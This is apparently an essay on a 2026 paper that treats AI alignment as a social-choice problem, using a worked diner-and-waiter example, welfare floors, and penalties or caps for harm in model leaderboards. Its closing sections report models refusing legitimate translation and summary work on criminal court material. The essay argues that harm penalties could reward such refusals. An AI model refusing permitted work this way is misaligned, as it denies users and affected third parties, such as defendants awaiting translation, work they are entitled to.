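An operator that had everybody's preferences would still need a way to combine them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for training AI models, and the same calculation could be used to compare models.

Each answer can be described by a list of features, and each person by how much she values each feature. A model's impact vector lists how much more of each feature the model delivers, on average, than a coin toss between the two available answers would. A person's welfare is the sum of the vector's entries, each multiplied by the value she places on that feature.

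Suppose the two complaints differ only in that the sharper draft has one more unit of force and one less unit of fairness to the waiter. The diner values a unit of force at £5 and doesn't care about fairness, and the waiter values a unit of fairness at £50 and doesn't care about force. A model that picks the sharper draft 90% of the time picks it 40 percentage points more often than chance, so its impact is +0.4 on force and −0.4 on fairness. The diner's welfare is 0.4 × £5 = £2, and the waiter's is −0.4 × £50 = −£20.

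| Chance of the sharper draft | Diner | Waiter | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +£2.00 | −£20.00 | −£18.00 |
| 50% | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| 30% | −£1.00 | +£10.00 | +£9.00 |
| 0% | −£2.50 | +£25.00 | +£22.50 |

The total is highest if the model never writes the sharper draft. Wojtowicz and colleagues also let a designer set a floor that nobody's welfare may fall below, then maximise the total within that limit. If neither man may lose more than £1, the model does best by writing the sharper draft 30% of the time. The diner then loses exactly £1, and the total falls from £22.50 to £9. If neither may lose anything, the model has to toss the coin.

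They prove that a floor always amounts to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. The £1 floor has the same effect as counting each of the diner's pounds ten times. With many kinds of request, a model has more room because it can compensate a person on one request for what she loses on another.

Their calculations use real choices in four settings: who should get a donated kidney, where a charity should send food, whom a vehicle should spare when some harm is unavoidable (a trolley problem), and which of several AI answers is best. They fitted a set of preferences to each participant's choices, then worked out how different ways of combining those preferences would affect each person.

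For the AI answers, which 2,387 people had compared, welfare varied widely. Some people did worse than they would have under a coin toss, both when the calculation maximised total welfare and when it imitated the usual method of training on pooled choices. Welfare floors removed those losses but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of that drop came from protecting a few people whose preferences, when satisfied, left everybody else worse off. In the kidney and food settings, participants mostly agreed on which option was better and differed in how strongly they felt, but with the AI answers and the trolley problems they disagreed about which was better.

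In these results, a person is harmed when the model makes choices she would not have made. Someone with a view on who should get a kidney need not be the patient who needs one, and a person comparing two complaints is not the waiter they are about. The method would count the waiter's preferences if they were in the data, but somebody has to collect them first.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the usual method of training on pooled choices has the same average impact as answering each request by choosing a labeller (a person who compared answers) by lottery and following her choice. A third party who never compares answers is never chosen, so the method leaves him out completely.

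Asking people how strongly they feel gives them a reason to exaggerate, and Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a labeller in pooled training can gain by doing so. Drawing one person at random and following her wishes on everything removes that temptation, but it takes no account of how strongly everyone else feels. It can lose almost all the available welfare when a few people care a great deal about something that most people mildly oppose, as when many diners would each gain £5 from complaints that cost a few waiters £50 each. That pattern did not generally arise in the four datasets, none of which was collected to find it.

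The method also assumes that a fixed list of features captures what people care about and that the designer knows which requests the model will receive.

### Subtract it, cap it or report it

An operator with an estimate of harm could deduct points for it from each model's rating. Say model A has 1120 points and harms somebody in 3 answers out of 1,000, while model B has 1100 points and does so in 1 out of 1,000. If the operator takes off 5 points for each harmful answer per 1,000, A leads by 1105 to 1095. If it takes off 15, B leads by 1085 to 1075. The winner depends on the penalty the operator chooses, and the votes can't be used to work out which penalty is right.

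The operator could avoid the exchange rate by setting a cap and listing only models that harm somebody in, say, at most 2 answers per 1,000. But a model at 1.9 would keep its full rating while a nearly identical model at 2.1 would be dropped from the list, and a company would gain nothing by reducing its model's rate from 1.9 to 0.1.

Printing the harm estimate beside the rating keeps the two numbers separate and lets readers decide how to weigh them. A housing authority and someone learning Italian could, and should, weigh them differently. But many readers want one number, and a betting market that pays out on "best AI model" will go on using the rating alone.

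Any of these arrangements gives power to whoever chooses the penalty, the cap or the way of measuring harm. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge this about their own floors and weights, and leave open who should set them. They also point out that existing methods already distribute harm implicitly, since the choice of labellers determines whose preferences count. An Arena rating gives the waiter's loss no weight beyond what the diner gives it, which is also a choice, though nobody had to defend it.

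Deducting points for harm would also make the rating harder to interpret. If a model fell from 1120 to 1075, readers couldn't tell whether users liked it less, its answers had harmed more people, or the operator had raised the penalty. A separate column for harm would probably be more useful, even if fewer people read it.

### Marking down answers that hurt nobody

Estimates of harm will include mistakes, and when harm is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose 20 of a model's 1,000 answers would hurt somebody, and a judge catches 18 of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. The judge then flags 49 harmless answers, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged answers would have hurt no one.

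A model could escape these penalties by refusing anything that sounds dangerous, and some models already refuse legitimate work. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) tested models on translating and summarising criminal court material, which inevitably describes crimes. Three AI judges found, by majority vote, that the models refused 6.4% of the translations and 7.2% of the summaries on content or ethical grounds. If a leaderboard marked answers down for their subject matter, a model that refused this work would look safer than one that did it.

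The judges agreed almost perfectly on whether a model had refused, but they could not consistently score whether it had toned down the text, so the researchers gave up on measuring that. Whether a complaint is unfair to a waiter seems closer to the second question.

One of the two errors is also easier to measure than the other. Kireyev can estimate how many users a refusal drives away from conversation logs alone, for about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations. The logs do not show whom the refusal protected, so a company that relied on them would see the users it lost through caution but not the harm it prevented.

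Refusals can also harm third parties. If a model declines a court interpreter's request to translate a witness statement, the defendant may wait longer in custody, though he took no part in the conversation. An estimate of harm that counts only what models write would leave out this harm.
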